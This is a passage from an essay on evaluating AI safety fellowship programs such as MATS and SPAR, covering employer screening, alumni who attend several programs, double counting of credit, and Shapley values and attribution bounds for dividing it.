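But mentors are senior researchers too, and fellowships use up their time. Nanda's weekly meetings with four pairs come to 72 hours over a 12-week program, before counting the applications and the sprint. At 40 hours saved per hire, employers would need to hire two of his eight fellows to make up for the meetings. (The meetings also produce papers and better researchers, so screening need not cover their whole cost.)

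Employers disagree about how long the screening should take. Some told Teichman they would like four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many people but would produce less research. Others found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. A simpler suggestion was for every mentor to complete a standard evaluation of the fellow's research taste, speed, communication and independence.

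If employers rely on fellowships to screen candidates, they may overlook people whom a fellowship wrongly rejected. Some of the benefit to employers could then come from fellows getting jobs that would otherwise have gone to equally good outsiders.

Hiring managers could help measure both replaceability and the value of screening. Thomas-Walters suggests asking them, when they hire, who the other finalists were and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. It would also be worth asking what stopped them from hiring both that candidate and the runner-up. "We didn't think they were good enough" points to a shortage of candidates, "we had one post" to a lack of funding or headcount, and "nobody could supervise them" to a shortage of senior staff.

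Managers would still be judging something that never happened, and they may like to think their choice was much better than the alternative. But they would have just compared the candidates, so they should know more about the runner-up than a fellow does. A researcher could check their answers against how long posts stay empty, how often employers advertise them again, and where runners-up work a year later.

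Employers have answered broader questions before. The organizers of Meta Coordination Forum 2023 asked 54 AI safety experts, including staff at OpenAI and DeepMind, which kinds of talent the field lacked most, and summarized answers from 19. Such surveys can show general shortages, but only questions about particular hires could show whether a program's alumni were replaceable.

### Careers with more than one fellowship

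Many alumni go through more than one program, and each program can list the same person as a success. In Clay's dataset of LinkedIn profiles, 139 of the 647 people (21.5%) had done at least one fellowship besides the one that put them in the dataset. Eighty had done another fellowship before that one and 72 had done one after, so some had done both.

Of the 218 people who did MATS, 33 had done another fellowship first, and 15 did one afterward. Clay found 13 people who had gone directly between MATS and SPAR, a part-time program that matches newcomers with research mentors. Another nine had gone between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA, an intensive course in machine learning engineering for safety research. The true numbers are probably higher, since people may leave a short or part-time program off their profiles.

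Clay thought it inefficient that 11% of alumni went on to another fellowship. One reader disagreed, because some people may need six months of funding and mentorship instead of three. Because some alumni attended more than one program, these 647 people would appear at least 786 times if every program listed all its alumni.

### How two programs can claim two careers

Suppose Ines's SPAR project gets her into MATS, and her MATS paper gets her a job in interpretability. If she had missed either program, she would have become a software engineer. SPAR and MATS can each truthfully say that there would be one fewer interpretability researcher without it, but adding their claims together would count her twice.

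*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* defends both claims but says it is a mistake to add them. In its example, a donor gives $1 million because one charity persuaded her to donate and another told her where to give. The donor and both charities were each necessary, so each can claim the full $1 million. But their combined impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if none of them had acted, which is still $1 million.

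The same method can also give too little credit. If MATS and LASR Labs had both offered Ines a place, and either would have led to the job, each program's counterfactual effect would be zero, even though she may have needed one of them to get it.

The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, avoids both problems. It imagines the parties joining one at a time and records how much each one adds on arrival. It then averages each party's contribution over all possible orders. For *n* parties, the share of party *i* is

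φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders, Pᵢ is the group that joined before *i*, and v is what a group would achieve by itself.

SPAR and MATS can be added in either order when dividing credit for Ines's career. In both orders, the first program adds nothing and the second adds the whole career, so each program averages half a career. They would also get half each if either program had been enough on its own, because whichever came first would add the whole career. As *Shapley values: an introductory example* points out, the shares always add up to the total, which prevents double counting.

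The method can also handle replaceability. Suppose an employer has one job and three equally good applicants. The employer adds nothing if it joins first and one filled job otherwise, so its share is 75%. Each applicant gets about 8%. These small shares reasonably reflect that none of the three was essential, but it is odd to give the two rejected applicants as much credit as the one who did the work.

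### Why people disagree about Shapley values

The main argument for Shapley values is that counterfactual claims can lead people to make bad decisions together. Suppose SPAR and MATS each spent $60,000 on Ines, and a funder thinks her entry into the field is worth $100,000. Each program looks worth funding on its own because it can claim the full $100,000, but the funder has paid $120,000 for both. Shapley values give each program $50,000 of the credit for its $60,000 cost, so the funder can see that the combination was not worth it.

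The answer changes if SPAR has already spent its money. MATS can now spend $60,000 to gain $100,000, so it should go ahead, even though its Shapley share is only $50,000. Critics conclude that dividing the credit misleads anyone deciding what to do next. Defenders reply that the calculation should treat money already spent as fixed. MATS then gets credit for the full $100,000, and both methods lead to the same decision.

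The defenders' reply works, but someone must first decide which choices are still open before calculating the shares. The shares also depend on how the parties are counted. If MATS's mentor counts separately from MATS, and SPAR, MATS and the mentor were all necessary, each gets a third. This raises the MATS side's credit from half to two thirds, although nothing about Ines's career has changed.

Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, argues that no single split of credit is correct when two causes act in sequence and produce part of the result jointly. He proposes reporting the least and the most credit each cause could reasonably get. Suppose Ines would have had no chance of a job in the field without either program, a 20% chance with SPAR alone, 30% with MATS alone, and 75% with both. If she would have got into MATS without SPAR, the remaining 25 percentage points come from the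 combination. SPAR can claim between 20 and 45 points, and MATS between 30 and 55.

The ranges are wider if SPAR got her into MATS. SPAR then also has a claim on what MATS achieved, so its range is 20 to 75 points and MATS's is 0 to 55. When programs feed into one another, as SPAR and MATS sometimes do, a precise share would hide a disagreement about what counts as credit.

Weitze also recommends solving the decision directly where possible and using his ranges mainly for communication. This seems right for fellowships. A funder choosing whether to renew MATS should ask what would happen without it, given which other programs will exist. A funder choosing a whole set of programs should compare their total cost with the total number of researchers they add, and neither funder needs to know what share of the credit for Ines belongs to MATS.

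Charities that recruit donors have faced the same problem. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income, has said that it counts a donor's gifts in full even if the charity evaluator GiveWell was also necessary. It wanted an incentive to work with such donors, and it acknowledged that others might call this double counting. Its guidance for 2025 gives a standard $10,000 of credit per pledge to the work that causes it, so that the organization and its partners do not both count the same impact. Fellowships could start more simply by reporting how many of their placed alumni had also attended another program.

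### Mentors, universities, funders and the fellow

Programs share credit for an alumnus's career with other people and institutions. Gurnee, for example, had a mentor at MATS but also spent years on a PhD at MIT. Some mentors might have supervised the same person without the program. The employer created the job, and the fellow did the work, often after turning down an easier or better-paid career.

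Funders can also claim some of the credit. MATS Research thanks Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy for donations it says it needs to run upcoming programs. A large funder can also count the same research twice. Coefficient Giving has supported both MATS and Apollo. If it credits its MATS grants with the founding of Apollo and its Apollo grant with everything Apollo has done since, the same research appears in the results of both.

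*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes surveys in 2020 and 2023 in which the funder Coefficient Giving asked a few hundred people to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. Unlike a MATS survey about MATS, this question lets people credit a friend, a book or a university course. The answers still depend on memory, and a fourth-place influence could have been essential or trivial. But if MATS asked its interpretability alumni the same question, it would learn how many name the program at all.
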